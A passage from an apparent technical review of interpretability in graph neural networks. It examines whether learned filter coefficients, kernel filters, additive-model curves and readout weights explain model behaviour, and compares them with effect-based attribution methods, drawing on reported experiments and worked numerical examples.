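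### Hop weights in GPR-GNN

GPR-GNN has one coefficient $\gamma_k$ for each power of the adjacency matrix from 0 to 10. A neighbour's score for a class counts in favour of that class when $\gamma_1$ is positive and against it when $\gamma_1$ is negative. Large coefficients on high powers suggest that information from distant nodes is useful, although those powers also bring in nearer nodes.

Chien and colleagues proved two results that connect the signs of the coefficients to the filter's response. The filter is low-pass if all the coefficients are non-negative, they sum to one, and at least one beyond $\gamma_0$ is positive, because every power of $\mu$ reaches its maximum at the smooth end. The filter is high-pass if $\gamma_k = (-\alpha)^k$ with $0 < \alpha < 1$ and there are enough terms. The sum then approaches $1/(1 + \alpha\mu)$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, this is about 0.67 at the smooth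 end and 2 at $\mu = -1$, where neighbours have opposite values.

They then trained the model on artificial graphs. Each graph had two classes of equal size, whose node features differed on average. They varied how much information the features and the edges carried, and whether edges mostly joined nodes of the same class or of different classes. On weakly homophilic graphs the coefficients decreased with distance, and on strongly homophilic ones they increased. On heterophilic graphs they zigzagged between positive and negative. When the graph was heterophilic but carried little information, the zigzag shrank with distance, so the model relied mainly on the first few steps.

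These patterns emerged from random starting values. In another experiment, Chien and colleagues started with all the weight on the tenth step. This mixes nodes so thoroughly that the untrained model gave every node the same label in 96 of 100 runs. Training shrank that weight, increased the others and brought accuracy to 98.79%. The final coefficients therefore reflect the data, not just the starting point.

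The signs were also as expected on real graphs. All coefficients were positive for PubMed (a citation network) and Photo (a network of products bought together). Some were negative for Actor (a network of actors who appear together) and Squirrel (a network of Wikipedia pages). On Actor, the largest coefficient was $\gamma_0$, which applies to the node's own score. Chien and colleagues concluded that most of the information in Actor is in the node features. Consistent with this, an ordinary neural network that didn't use the graph beat most graph models on that dataset.

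### Coefficients that sit at known frequencies

He, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *BernNet*, objected that GPR-GNN's coefficients are hard to interpret in general. The two results above cover only a small subset of possible sequences, and a learned sequence with mixed signs may belong to neither group. Their own model uses a different polynomial:

$$h(\lambda) = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \theta_k \binom{K}{k} \left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^{K-k} \left(\frac{\lambda}{2}\right)^{k}, \qquad \theta_k \ge 0 .$$

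Each term is a bump centred at $\lambda = 2k/K$. With $K = 10$, the coefficients $\theta_0, \theta_1, \theta_2, \dots$ control the response near frequencies 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 2. Equal coefficients give a flat filter that passes all frequencies, and steadily decreasing ones give a low-pass filter. A plot of the coefficients looks roughly like the response, so they can be read without conversion.

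The match is exact only at the two ends, because neighbouring bumps overlap. Suppose the eleven coefficients alternate between 1 and 0. The terms then add up to $h(\lambda) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(1 + (1-\lambda)^{10}\big)$, which stays very close to 0.5 for frequencies between about 0.5 and 1.5, half the range. When neighbouring coefficients differ a lot, it is therefore safer to read the curve than the coefficients.

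He et al. tested BernNet on 50 images, treating each as a graph with every pixel joined to its four neighbours. They applied five known filters to the images and trained several models to reproduce the results. For a filter with several peaks, the average squared error was 1.0 for BernNet, 4.7 for GPR-GNN and 50.5 for the standard graph convolution. For a filter that passes only middle frequencies, the errors were 0.04, 3.5 and 25.9. BernNet's readable coefficients didn't limit what it could learn. However, the test measured error in the filtered images, and a model can reproduce an image well while misjudging the filter's response at frequencies that are weak in that image.

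On real graphs, BernNet learned a nearly flat filter for Actor and filters with several peaks for Squirrel and for Chameleon, another network of Wikipedia pages. The table combines these findings with those for GPR-GNN. The second column gives the average share of a node's neighbours that have its label. The accuracies, in per cent, come from He and colleagues' experiments.

| Graph | Same label | Learned filter | No graph | GPR-GNN | BernNet |
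|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed | 79% | GPR-GNN: all coefficients positive | 85.9 | 88.5 | 88.5 |
| Photo | 85% | GPR-GNN: all coefficients positive | 84.7 | 93.9 | 93.6 |
| Chameleon | 25% | BernNet: several peaks | 46.9 | 67.3 | 68.3 |
| Squirrel | 22% | GPR-GNN: zigzag; BernNet: several peaks | 31.0 | 50.2 | 51.4 |
| Actor | 22% | GPR-GNN: largest on the node itself; BernNet: nearly flat | 40.2 | 39.9 | 41.8 |
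| Texas | 6% | GPR-GNN: alternating signs, shrinking with distance | 91.5 | 93.0 | 93.1 |

The Actor dataset is the best case for reading filters as explanations. Two models with different polynomials both learned filters that indicate the edges matter little, and accuracy without the graph supports this.

On Texas, a network of 183 university web pages, using the graph raised accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. Each test set contained about 37 pages, so the gain was roughly half a page more classified correctly. GPR-GNN's alternating signs therefore need more caution here, even though they look like a clear finding about how linked pages differ. A filter's shape describes how the model uses neighbours but doesn't show how much it benefits from them.

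BernNet was the most accurate model on Chameleon and Squirrel, which led He and colleagues to suggest that these datasets may require filters with several peaks. But its lead over GPR-GNN was about one point on each, within the reported uncertainty, so the accuracies don't establish that the extra peaks matter.

The share of same-label neighbours is also a crude guide to what a filter should look like. Actor and Squirrel have almost the same share, yet the graph is nearly useless on Actor and very useful on Squirrel. Both have five classes, so if the classes were equally large, edges drawn at random would already give a share of 20%.

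### Filter shapes in work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers still read filters in much the same way. In *Convex–Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks* (2026), the low-pass part dominated the learned filter on PubMed and a homophilic network of Wikipedia articles. *Modeling Heterophily in Multiplex Graphs* (2026) trains a low-pass and a high-pass filter together. On Amazon data with low homophily, the two complemented each other, which the paper interprets as evidence that the model doesn't rely on smoothing alone. *Data-Driven Graph Filters via Adaptive Spectral Shaping* (2026) makes the reading more direct by building the response from a few bumps with learned centres and widths, which the paper presents as showing which frequencies matter.

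Controlled experiments fit the usual reading less neatly. In *HeroFilter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) generated nine graphs in which the average share of neighbours with a different label ran from 10% to 90%, and trained a filter on each. At 10%, the filter passed both low and middle frequencies strongly, and at 90% it still passed low frequencies strongly. The usual reading predicts a pure low-pass filter in the first case and a pure high-pass filter in the second. The paper also offers a supporting theorem, but it only gives a lower bound on the average response, which by itself doesn't rule out a steady relationship between that response and label disagreement. The trained filters are better evidence, and they make it risky to infer from a filter's shape whether neighbours share a label.

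The model's limits can also shape the curve. On Chameleon, BernNet learned a filter with several peaks, using a polynomial of degree ten. When *Convex–Concave Quadratic Spectral Filtering for Graph Neural Networks* restricted JacobiConv to degree two, JacobiConv learned a plain low-pass filter on the same graph. A quadratic can't have several peaks, so someone who saw only JacobiConv's curve would draw a different conclusion about the graph.

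Other parts of a model can change what a filter's curve means. *Polynomial Neural Sheaf Diffusion* (2025) reports filters that suppress the lowest frequencies on homophilic graphs, the opposite of what one would expect. But the model uses a modified Laplacian, under which neighbours need not have equal values at low frequencies, and a separate path adds high frequencies back in.

Many models also have more than one curve to read, so describing a single filter can't summarise them. *Generalized Linear Graph Representation* (2026) has a separate response in each layer and notes that the responses may differ between training runs. In *Semi-supervised Graph Anomaly Detection via Robust Homophily Learning* (2025), each feature channel has its own filter, and the curves differ between channels.

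Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reject the language of frequencies altogether. In sound or images, a frequency describes a wave that repeats as one moves along the signal. A general graph has no consistent direction, so its eigenvectors are not frequencies in this sense. They add that on a graph with $n$ nodes and distinct eigenvalues, a polynomial of degree $n-1$ can produce any response exactly. In their view, low-pass and high-pass behaviour comes simply from adding or subtracting neighbours' values.

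The first objection is fair, but the readings above don't depend on repeating waves, only on eigenvalues measuring differences across edges, which follows from the formula for $\lambda_i$. Jiang and colleagues go too far when they argue that the Laplacian can't explain low-pass behaviour. Adding each node's value to its normalised neighbours' values is the filter $2I - L$, whose response, $2 - \lambda$, is highest at the smooth end. Both accounts describe the same filter, though "sums and differences over neighbours" may well be clearer for most readers.

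### Filters as templates

One can also read a filter as a search for a pattern. In matched filtering, radar engineers detect a known pulse in a noisy recording by sliding a copy of the pulse along the recording and noting where the two match best. Stankovic and Mandic argue that graph convolution also performs matched filtering.

In their example, a signal starts as a single pulse at one node of an eight-node graph. Adding three times the pulse's normalised spread to its neighbours creates a first pattern, in which the neighbours have the same sign as the centre. Using a factor of −2.5 instead creates a second pattern, in which they have the opposite sign. The matching filters have the same coefficients as the patterns: 1 and 3 for the first, and 1 and −2.5 for the second. When each filter runs over its own pattern, the output is highest at the node where the pulse started. The coefficients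 therefore show how to construct the pattern a filter detects when that pattern spreads from one node in this way, but the relation is much more complicated for other signals.

This reading shows why tying the two coefficients together, as Kipf and Welling did in the standard graph convolution, limits the filter to detecting patterns in which neighbours have the same sign. Stankovic and Mandic recommend leaving the two coefficients free.

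They also trained a small network with two such filters to tell noisy versions of similar patterns apart, and it classified 100 new signals almost perfectly. This shows that two-coefficient filters are enough for the task, but a network can separate two patterns without learning the exact coefficients for either.

The filter's output peaks at a particular node, but its coefficients are the same at every node, so they can't show which node mattered. In the two-node graph, swapping the nodes leaves both the coefficients and the response unchanged. In a gene model, the filter coefficients alone could show that distant genes contribute, but not which ones.

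In *A Generalized Tikhonov Layer for Interpretable-by-design Graph Neural Networks*, Tremblay, Ricaud and Bianchi (2026) present a model that learns one curve for the whole graph and a separate score for each node. The score is large where the node's own features drive the output and small where its surroundings do. They trained the model to distinguish graphs with two communities from rewired graphs without them, and varied whether the features or the edges carried the signal. The learned curve was practically the same in every case, so someone reading only the curve couldn't have told which carried the signal. Only the node scores changed, from large when the features were informative to small when the edges were. The node scores aren't fixed weights, however, because a second network computes them for each graph.

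### Molecular fingerprints

Molecules pose the problem of location in a different form, because atom 17 in one molecule doesn't correspond to atom 17 in another. Chemists are interested in substructures, such as a ring or an acid group, wherever they occur. In *Convolutional Networks on Graphs for Learning Molecular Fingerprints* (2015), Duvenaud, Maclaurin and colleagues found a way to trace a weight to a substructure.

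A traditional molecular fingerprint is a list of zeros and ones. An algorithm describes each atom together with its surroundings, out to a growing radius, and converts each description into a position on the list by a fixed, arbitrary rule. Duvenaud and colleagues replaced the rule with a trainable one:

$$f = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{a} \mathrm{softmax}\big(r_a^{(\ell)} W_\ell\big).$$

Here $r_a^{(\ell)}$ describes atom $a$ and its surroundings out to radius $\ell$, and $W_\ell$ holds learned weights. The softmax distributes a total weight of 1 over the entries of the fingerprint $f$, so similar surroundings add to similar entries. A linear layer then predicts a property such as solubility from $f$.

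To explain the model, they looked at the linear layer to find the fingerprint entry with the strongest effect on the prediction. They then searched the molecules for the atoms and surroundings that contributed most to this entry, and displayed those fragments. For solubility, the top entry responded most to fragments containing an OH group, which is known to make molecules dissolve in water. The entry most predictive of insolubility responded to repeated rings without polar groups. For toxicity, the fragments were sulphur attached to an aromatic ring in one dataset and fused aromatic rings, which include known carcinogens, in another.

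The output weight only selects the entry here. The entry's meaning comes from running the model on data, as with class activation maps, so this isn't a weight-based score. The displayed fragments are only the strongest examples, and an entry may respond to others. Still, the results agreed with established chemistry, though no one supplied a list of candidate substructures.

### Filters that are themselves small graphs

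Graph kernel networks make each filter a small graph with trainable edges, so people can draw the trained filter, which they can't do with a fingerprint entry. Training adjusts the filter's adjacency matrix, as *TGNN* (2023) describes, and often its node features too. RWGNN (Nikolentzos and Vazirgiannis, 2020) applies its filters to the whole input graph, while later models compare filters with each node's neighborhood.

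A graph kernel is a function that measures how similar two graphs are. These networks mostly use the random-walk kernel, which counts the walks that two graphs have in common. Proszewska and Siddharth (2026), in *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs*, give it as

$$K(G, F) = \sum_{p=0}^{P} s^{\top} A_\times^{\,p}\, s .$$

The matrix $A_\times$ belongs to a product graph, in which each node is a pair of one node from the input $G$ and one from the filter $F$. Two pairs are linked if their nodes are linked in both graphs, so a walk on the product graph is a simultaneous walk on $G$ and $F$. The vector $s$ holds the similarity between the features of the two nodes in each pair. Every operation is smooth, so ordinary training can adjust the filter.

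The "similarity" between a filter and a graph can be higher when their shapes differ than when they match. If nodes have no features, the number of common walks of a given length is the number in one graph times the number in the other. A path of three nodes has four walks of length one, and a triangle has six, so a filter shaped like the path scores 4 × 4 = 16 on another such path but 4 × 6 = 24 on a triangle. Node features can counteract this, but a drawing of a filter still may not show what the filter detects.

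In most of these networks, several more layers process the similarities before the prediction, so it is hard to tell which class a filter supports. *Graph Kernel Convolutions for Interpretable Classification* (Proszewska and Siddharth, 2024) replaces those layers with a single linear one. Its GKConv classifier compares each filter with the surroundings of every node, rescales the responses and sets negative ones to zero. It then pools them over the nodes, for example by averaging. Each pooled response has one readout weight per class, and a positive weight means that the presence of the filter's pattern raises the score for that class. Training also includes a term that rewards filters for responding to their own class and not to others.

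The test used artificial graphs containing either a ring of five nodes or a "house", a square with a triangle on top. The classifier's two five-node filters came to resemble the ring and the house, and each had a positive weight for its own class and a negative weight for the other. The signs are weak evidence by themselves, because the designers had set the same pattern before training. The filters' resemblance to the shapes is more convincing. Versions with extra layers or without the special training term were about as accurate, at 98% to 100%, but their filters looked less like the two shapes, so high accuracy evidently doesn't guarantee readable filters.

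On real data, the readable version had mixed results. It reached 51.8% on a three-class film dataset, against 51.6% for the best of the other kernel networks. On COLLAB, a dataset of scientific collaborations, it reached 62.8% against 71.9%.

Another kernel network, in *Graph Kernel Neural Networks* (2021), also recovered recognisable patterns when its task was to detect a given small graph. To find which filters mattered most, the paper set each filter's response to zero and remeasured the loss, rather than relying on weight size. *Descriptive Kernel Convolution Network with Improved Random Walk Kernel* (2024) explains that a filter need not resemble its inputs because ordinary training rewards filters for separating the classes, and a shape can do that without being common in either class.

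Proszewska and Siddharth (2026) tested how much these networks depend on the shapes they display. When they randomly altered the nodes or edges of the learned filters, the explanations of individual predictions mostly changed little, which suggests that the networks weren't using the learned shapes as intended. Many filters were also redundant, responding to the same inputs. On the ring-and-house data, two kernel networks were more than 99% accurate, but their filters scored 0.68 and 0.80 for similarity to the true shapes, where 1 is a perfect match.

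## Designing graph models so that their weights can be read

Ordinary training rewards only correct outputs, so a model can be accurate without having readable weights. Some researchers therefore hold that weights explain a model only if its architecture or training gives them a fixed meaning.

### A graph convolution without nonlinear layers

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Simplifying Graph Convolutional Networks*, removed the nonlinear function between the layers of a standard graph convolution. The weight matrices of the $K$ layers then collapse into one:

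$$\mathrm{softmax}(S \cdots S\,X\,\Theta_1 \cdots \Theta_K) = \mathrm{softmax}(S^K X\, \Theta).$$

$S$ is the rescaled adjacency matrix with self-loops that Kipf and Welling use. Multiplying by $S^K$ smooths each feature over neighbourhoods of up to $K$ steps and uses no learned weights. $\Theta$ has one weight per feature and class, so training this model, called SGC, is logistic regression on the smoothed features.

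Before the softmax, node $i$ has the following score for a given class:

$$z_i = \sum_j \sum_f (S^K)_{ij}\; x_{jf}\; \Theta_f .$$

Each term corresponds to one node $j$ and one feature $f$, and the terms add up exactly to the score. The three factors in each term are how much of node $j$ reaches node $i$, the value of feature $f$ at node $j$, and the weight of feature $f$ for the class.

Suppose papers A, B and C form a chain of citations, and $K = 2$. The word "kernel" has a weight of 2.0 and "network" a weight of 0.5. "Network" appears four times in A and twice in B, and "kernel" appears once in C. The entries of $S^2$ are 0.417 for A with itself and for C with itself, 0.340 between B and either A or C, and 0.167 between A and C.

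| Term | In the score of A | In the score of C |
|---|---|---|
| "network" in A | 0.417 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.83 | 0.167 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.33 |
| "network" in B | 0.340 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.34 | 0.340 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.34 |
| "kernel" in C | 0.167 × 1 × 2.0 = 0.33 | 0.417 × 1 × 2.0 = 0.83 |
| Total | 1.51 | 1.51 |

The two papers get the same score for different reasons. "Network" contributes most to A's score (1.17 against 0.33) and "kernel" contributes most to C's (0.83 against 0.67). Ranking the words by $\Theta$ alone would put "kernel" first for both. A node's or feature's contribution is the whole product, and $\Theta$ is only one factor in it. The softmax also compares classes, so a word that adds the same amount to every class has no effect on the prediction, however large its weights.

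This simplicity barely reduces accuracy on citation networks. Wu and colleagues measured 81.0% accuracy for SGC on Cora, against 81.4% for the standard network, and 78.9% against 79.0% on PubMed. On Citeseer, SGC scored a point higher. SGC did worse on molecules. It scored far below a more expressive network on NCI1, a set of compounds tested against cancer cells, and its average error on a quantum chemistry dataset was 0.03, while the best models reached 0.01.

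### One curve per feature and one for distance

In SGC, doubling a word's count always doubles its contribution. Bechler-Speicher, Globerson and Gilad-Bachrach (2024), in *The Intelligible and Effective Graph Neural Additive Networks*, replaced the straight lines with curves. Their model, GNAN, computes

$$[h_i]_k = \sum_j \frac{1}{n_i(d_{ij})}\; \rho\!\left(\frac{1}{1 + d_{ij}}\right) f_k(x_{jk}),$$

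where $d_{ij}$ is the number of edges on the shortest path between nodes $i$ and $j$, and $n_i(d)$ is the number of nodes at distance $d$ from node $i$. Training learns one function $f_k$ for each feature and one function $\rho$ for distance. Adding up $[h_i]_k$ over the features gives a node's score, and adding over the nodes as well gives a graph's score.

Each function is a small neural network with thousands of weights, but nobody has to read them. A function with one input can be plotted in full, so the plots together describe the model completely.

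For Mutagenicity, a dataset of molecules that do or don't cause mutations, the only features are 14 atom types. The whole model fits into one figure with 14 bars, a distance curve and a constant of −5.67. The bars for calcium, sodium and lithium raise the score, those for nitrogen and phosphorus slightly lower it, and distant atoms matter less than near ones. The constant is easy to misread because the formula applies it to every atom and multiplies it by the distance factor, so an atom with a small positive bar still lowers the score wherever that factor is positive. The bars therefore show how atom types compare with one another, but not how adding an atom changes the score.

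Álvarez-Rodríguez, Azzolin and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Additive Models disentangling feature, topology, and interactions*, point out that the two kinds of curve have no fixed scale. Multiplying every $f_k$ by a number and dividing $\rho$ by the same number leaves all predictions unchanged. If the number is −1, every plot turns upside down, so neither plot alone shows whether calcium raises the score. The product $\rho \cdot f_k$ does show this, and Bechler-Speicher and colleagues plot it as a heatmap of atom types against distances. Rescaling also preserves the relative heights within the distance curve, which supports the use of GNAN in *Robust and Interpretable Graph Neural Networks for Power Systems State Estimation* (2026) to see how far influence reaches across a power grid.

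Scores for individual nodes depend on how one groups the terms. In an example from Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues, node $u$ has a feature contribution of 1 and its neighbour $v$ has none. The distance factor is 1 for a node itself and 0.5 for a neighbour. Adding up what each node receives gives 1 for $u$ and 0.5 for $v$, so $v$ looks relevant only because it is next to $u$. Adding up what each node sends, as one formula in the original GNAN paper does, gives 1.5 for $u$ and 0 for $v$, which removes the problem in this example.

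On two artificial datasets where the relevant nodes are known, GNAN's node scores reached AUCs of only 0.71 and 0.45. Its predictions were also poor on both datasets, with more than three times the error of an ordinary graph network on the first. This may explain the low AUCs, since node scores can't reveal a pattern the model hasn't learned.

### Filtering first, then one curve per feature

GNAN needs a separate network for every feature and the distances between all pairs of nodes. Reddy, Saketh and Chandran, in *Interpretable and Parameter Efficient Graph Neural Additive Models with Random Fourier Features*, reduce both costs. Their model, G-NAMRFF, first applies one learned filter to all features, $\tilde X = \sum_{r=0}^{R} \alpha_r \tilde L^r X$, where $\tilde L$ is the normalised Laplacian. It then passes each filtered value through a curve for that feature and adds the results:

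$$z_i = \sum_k f_k(\tilde x_{ik}), \qquad f_k(\tilde x) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{M}} \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_{km} \cos(2\pi a_m \tilde x + b_m).$$

The cosines are random Fourier features, which approximate the kernel $\exp(-(\tilde x_{ik} - \tilde x_{jk})^2 / 2s^2)$. This kernel is close to 1 when two nodes have similar filtered values and close to 0 when they don't, and the width $s$ determines how similar the values must be. Using it builds in the expectation that similar nodes get similar outputs. The kernel takes the graph into account because the filtered values already include the neighbours. Comparing all pairs of nodes would be slow, so the model draws $M$ random frequencies $a_m$ and offsets $b_m$ for the cosines instead. Training adjusts only the weights $w_{km}$ and the filter coefficients $\alpha_r$.

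With $D$ features and one output, the model has $DM + R + 1$ parameters. For 100 features, 100 cosines and a filter of order 5, that is 10,006 parameters, compared with about 1.7 million for a typical GNAN. Reddy and colleagues report this as a 168-fold reduction, but it doesn't apply to ordinary graph networks. With the settings they used for Cora, the formula gives about 143,000 parameters for a single output, while Kipf and Welling's network for Cora has about 23,000 for all seven classes.

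The table shows the accuracies, in per cent, that Reddy and colleagues measured. GCN is the standard graph convolutional network, and the last column gives the best accuracy among four ordinary graph networks, including GCN.

| Dataset | G-NAMRFF | GNAN | GCN | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 79.8 | 77.9 | 81.2 | 81.2 |
| Citeseer | 69.5 | 65.2 | 71.2 | 76.0 |
| PubMed | 77.3 | 75.1 | 78.5 | 78.8 |
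| Cornell | 73.5 | 71.8 | 65.9 | 75.9 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 70.0 | 69.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| ogbn-products | 72.1 | out of memory | 75.6 | 79.5 |
| Proteins | 69.9 | 59.6 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
| Mutag | 79.8 | 67.4 | 68.1 | 68.1 |
| Mutagenicity | 71.7 | 66.6 | 75.7 | 75.7 |
| NCI1 | 66.1 | 50.9 | 66.4 | 68.2 |
| PTC | 61.9 | 55.1 | 57.0 | 57.1 |

The paper's claim that G-NAMRFF matches or outperforms ordinary networks is somewhat overstated. GCN scores higher than G-NAMRFF on eight of the eleven datasets, usually by less than two points, and G-NAMRFF beats all four ordinary networks only on Mutag and PTC.

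GNAN's accuracy is more uncertain. In the original experiments, it was best or second-best on 9 of 13 tasks and reached 76.9% on NCI1, but Reddy and colleagues got only 50.9% there. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.651 on NCI1, against 0.868 for the best ordinary network. Both retests come from papers that propose a rival model, and their set-ups differ from the original. Still, it seems unsafe to assume that GNAN is as accurate as a black-box model on molecules.

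Reddy and colleagues read the size of each $\alpha_r$ as the importance of neighbours $r$ steps away. This reading can be badly wrong, because every power of the Laplacian also brings in nearer nodes. For example, the coefficients 1, −2 and 1 give the filter $I - 2\tilde L + \tilde L^2 = (I - \tilde L)^2$, which is the square of the normalised adjacency matrix. In a graph without triangles, this filter ignores direct neighbours and uses only the node itself and nodes two steps away, even though the step-one coefficient is the largest in magnitude.

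Filtering first also means that the score no longer splits exactly among neighbours. *Learning Interpretable Tumor Microenvironment Representations by Fitting Pan-Cancer Cell State-Niche Correlation* (2026) explains why a nonlinear step after mixing prevents an exact split. If two neighbours send 1 and 2 and a curve squares their sum, the output is 9. Separately, the neighbours would have produced 1 and 4, and the remaining 4 can't be attributed to either one alone. G-NAMRFF's score therefore splits exactly only by feature, whereas GNAN applies its curves before mixing, so its score splits by both feature and node.

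When the genes are the nodes, no gene has its own weight in these designs, just as in a standard graph convolution, and GNAN uses a single curve for all genes. SGC and GNAN can still calculate each gene's contribution to one patient's prediction, but ranking genes for all patients would require averaging those contributions over data.

### Penalties during training

In *Improving Molecular Graph Neural Network Explainability with Orthonormalization and Induced Sparsity*, Henderson, Clevert and Montanari (2021) changed the training but not the architecture to improve class activation maps, which combine readout weights with activations. These maps are hard to read when a prediction uses many channels or when several channels carry the same information.

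Their first penalty, batch representation orthonormalisation, is meant to make the channels independent of one another. The second encourages the model to rely on few readout weights. It uses the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

$$g = \frac{\sum_{j}\sum_{j'} \big|\,|w_j| - |w_{j'}|\,\big|}{2(n^2 - n)\,\overline{|w|}} .$$

Here $n$ is the number of readout weights for one prediction task and $\overline{|w|}$ is their average absolute size. Four equal weights give 0, and four weights with only one non-zero give 1. Training minimises the usual loss divided by $g^5$, so the loss is multiplied by 32 when $g = 0.5$. The common L1 penalty on the sum of absolute weights can bring weight size and importance closer together, but Henderson and colleagues avoided it because shrinking the weights hurts the prediction of continuous values.

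The penalties were tested on tasks where the correct atoms are known, with 80 training runs for each combination. The gains were mostly small. For a standard graph convolution that had to detect benzene rings, the average AUC of the activation maps went from 0.989 to 0.990. When the molecule had to contain three different groups, it rose from 0.621 to 0.646. A variant that uses gradients improved more on the benzene task, from 0.692 to 0.732. The sparsity penalty alone did about as well in all three cases.

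The results are less encouraging for maps that used only the largest readout weight. On the three-group task, these maps scored 0.556 without penalties and 0.555 with both, so the penalties evidently didn't make the largest weight a better explanation on that task.

Henderson and colleagues also showed maps for 24 molecules to 15 medicinal chemists at Bayer. The chemists chose maps from the penalised model more often than chance would predict, while their votes for the unpenalised maps couldn't be distinguished from votes for random ones. This is good evidence that the penalties make maps more convincing to experts. Nobody knows whether the maps were also more correct, because the true contribution of each atom to properties such as solubility is unknown.

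The penalties made training slower and predictions less accurate. Training with orthonormalisation took about four times as long. In the model for ten chemical properties, the share of variance explained fell for every property. The drop was typically 0.03 to 0.06, but for one measure of solubility with little data, the share fell from 0.47 to 0.34.

### Interactions between features

An additive model can't represent the effect of a gene that matters only when another gene is silent. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that adding pairs of features would greatly increase the size of their model. With 100 features there are 4,950 pairs, each of which would need a surface instead of a curve. GNAN has a similar problem with graph structure, which it represents only through distances between nodes. Álvarez-Rodríguez and colleagues give two six-node graphs that GNAN can't distinguish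 because their distances are identical, although only one contains triangles.

Their own model, AMIGA, allows one kind of interaction. It counts how often each node takes part in small recurring patterns, or motifs, and gives the node the score

$$z_v = F(x_v) + S(c_v) + A(x_v)\,B(c_v),$$

where $x_v$ holds the node's features and $c_v$ its motif counts. Subtracting each function's average over the training graphs fixes how much of the score belongs to features, to structure and to their interaction. In one molecule, the interaction between bromine and a particular motif contributed −0.64 at each of three bromine atoms, which an additive model of atom types and motifs would have missed. AMIGA was more accurate than GNAN on eight of ten datasets, but ordinary networks remained ahead on most of the real ones. The fixed split also stops at the three parts: different sets of curves can still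 add up to the same $F$.

*B-cos GNNs* (Groß, Solanki and Wolf, 2026) allows far more interaction. Each unit responds strongly only when its input points in nearly the same direction as its weights. For any input, the whole network reduces to a single matrix, $\hat y = W(x)\,x$, so the prediction again splits exactly by node and feature, with a small loss of accuracy. But $W(x)$ changes with the input, so each explanation covers only one prediction and there is no fixed list of weights to read.

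### Correlated inputs

Even a perfectly linear model can have ambiguous weights. If two words always appear together, weights of 1 and 1, 2 and 0, or 5 and −3 all give the same predictions. Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, would select 1 and 1, and a penalty that favours few large weights would select 2 and 0. The weights then reflect the penalty as much as the data. (Correlation can also put a large weight on a suppressor variable, an input unrelated to the outcome that cancels noise in another.)

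Smoothing over a graph makes this worse. Suppose two papers cite each other, and one word appears only in the first and another only in the second. After one multiplication by $S$, both words have the value 0.5 in both papers, and SGC can't distinguish them. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2022) found the same effect on a larger scale in *Feature Overcorrelation in Deep Graph Neural Networks*. They placed 100 random, almost uncorrelated features on the Cora graph and multiplied them repeatedly by the rescaled adjacency matrix, as SGC does, and the features became more and more correlated. A larger $K$ therefore lets SGC use more distant papers but makes its weights less certain.

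Learned curves have the same weakness. *Sparse Neural Additive Model* (2022) proves that a feature's learned curve approaches the true one, up to a constant, if the feature is independent of all the others, which is rarely true of genes. When features are correlated, their curves can contain large contributions that cancel out. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (Siems, Ripken and colleagues, 2023) penalises correlation between the transformed features and reports that this makes importance scores more stable with little loss of accuracy.

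A penalised model's choice of inputs can be stable but still arbitrary. If two inputs are identical, the model uses one and drops the other, although the data favour neither. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, also simulated an outcome that depended directly on three inputs, one of which was nearly the square of a fourth. Models with the correct three inputs had an average error of 0.528. Replacing the near-square input with the fourth gave 0.539, a difference about the size of the variation between runs.

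Published readings of GNAN and G-NAMRFF conflict over the word "children". Both models learned to sort PubMed papers by type of diabetes. In GNAN, the word counts against type 1 diabetes and for gestational diabetes. In G-NAMRFF, it counts most strongly for type 1, which Reddy and colleagues consider medically sensible because type 1 often affects children. Each reading may describe its model correctly, but they can't both be right about what the word indicates about a paper. Zhang, Martinelli and John recommend giving experts several equally accurate models to compare instead of a single one.

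## Measuring effects on the output instead of weight size

The model multiplies each weight by an activation and passes the result through further layers, so even a huge weight has no effect if its activation is always zero or if later layers don't use the output of the unit it leads to. Some researchers therefore define importance as how far the prediction moves when an input, a unit or a weight changes, which depends on the weights, the activations and the data together. Yu, Li and colleagues (2017) made a related point in *NISP*, that a unit in a deep network can look unimportant in its own layer but contribute a lot to important units in later layers.

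### Weights and effects in a linear model

In a linear model, the output is $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$. The gradient for gene $j$ is the rate at which the output changes as the gene's expression rises, which is $w_j$ for every patient. Gradient times input is $w_j x_j$, the amount the gene adds to one patient's output. Perturbation methods replace the gene's value with a reference value $r$ and run the model again, which lowers the output by $w_j(x_j - r)$. If $r$ is zero, this equals gradient times input.

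Two invented genes show how far these measures can differ:

| | Gene 1 | Gene 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, and also gradient | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Average expression | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Standard deviation between patients | 0.1 | 2.0 |
| One patient's expression | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| Gradient times input for this patient | 10.0 | 1.5 |
| Change from replacing the value with the average | 0 | 1.0 |
| Typical size of that change over all patients | 0.2 | 1.0 |

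Gene 1 has four times the weight, but its expression hardly varies, so it explains little of the difference between patients. Gradient times input gives gene 1 even more importance, because the score includes the 10 points that the gene adds to nearly every patient's output.

Standardising the genes, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, removes the conflict. The weights become 0.2 and 1.0, which are exactly the typical effects in the last row. This is a good reason for Kong's rule of standardising genes before training. In a linear model with standardised inputs, reading weights and measuring typical effects give the same ranking. (They also share the same faults, including large values for suppressor variables.)

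### Hidden layers and graph convolutions

Standardising isn't enough once a network has hidden layers. Suppose the earlier three-gene network A–B–C has no offsets, and its hidden units output zero when their total is negative. For a patient with expression values of 1, 1 and 2, A's hidden unit outputs 0.2, C's outputs 0.5, and B's outputs 0 because its total is −0.6. The network's output is 1.0 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

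Layer-wise relevance propagation, another common method, starts with the output and divides it backwards, layer by layer, among the units that produced it. In the version that Chereda and colleagues used on breast cancer data, unit $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i\, w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{k} a_{k}\, w_{kj}^{+}}\; R_j ,$$

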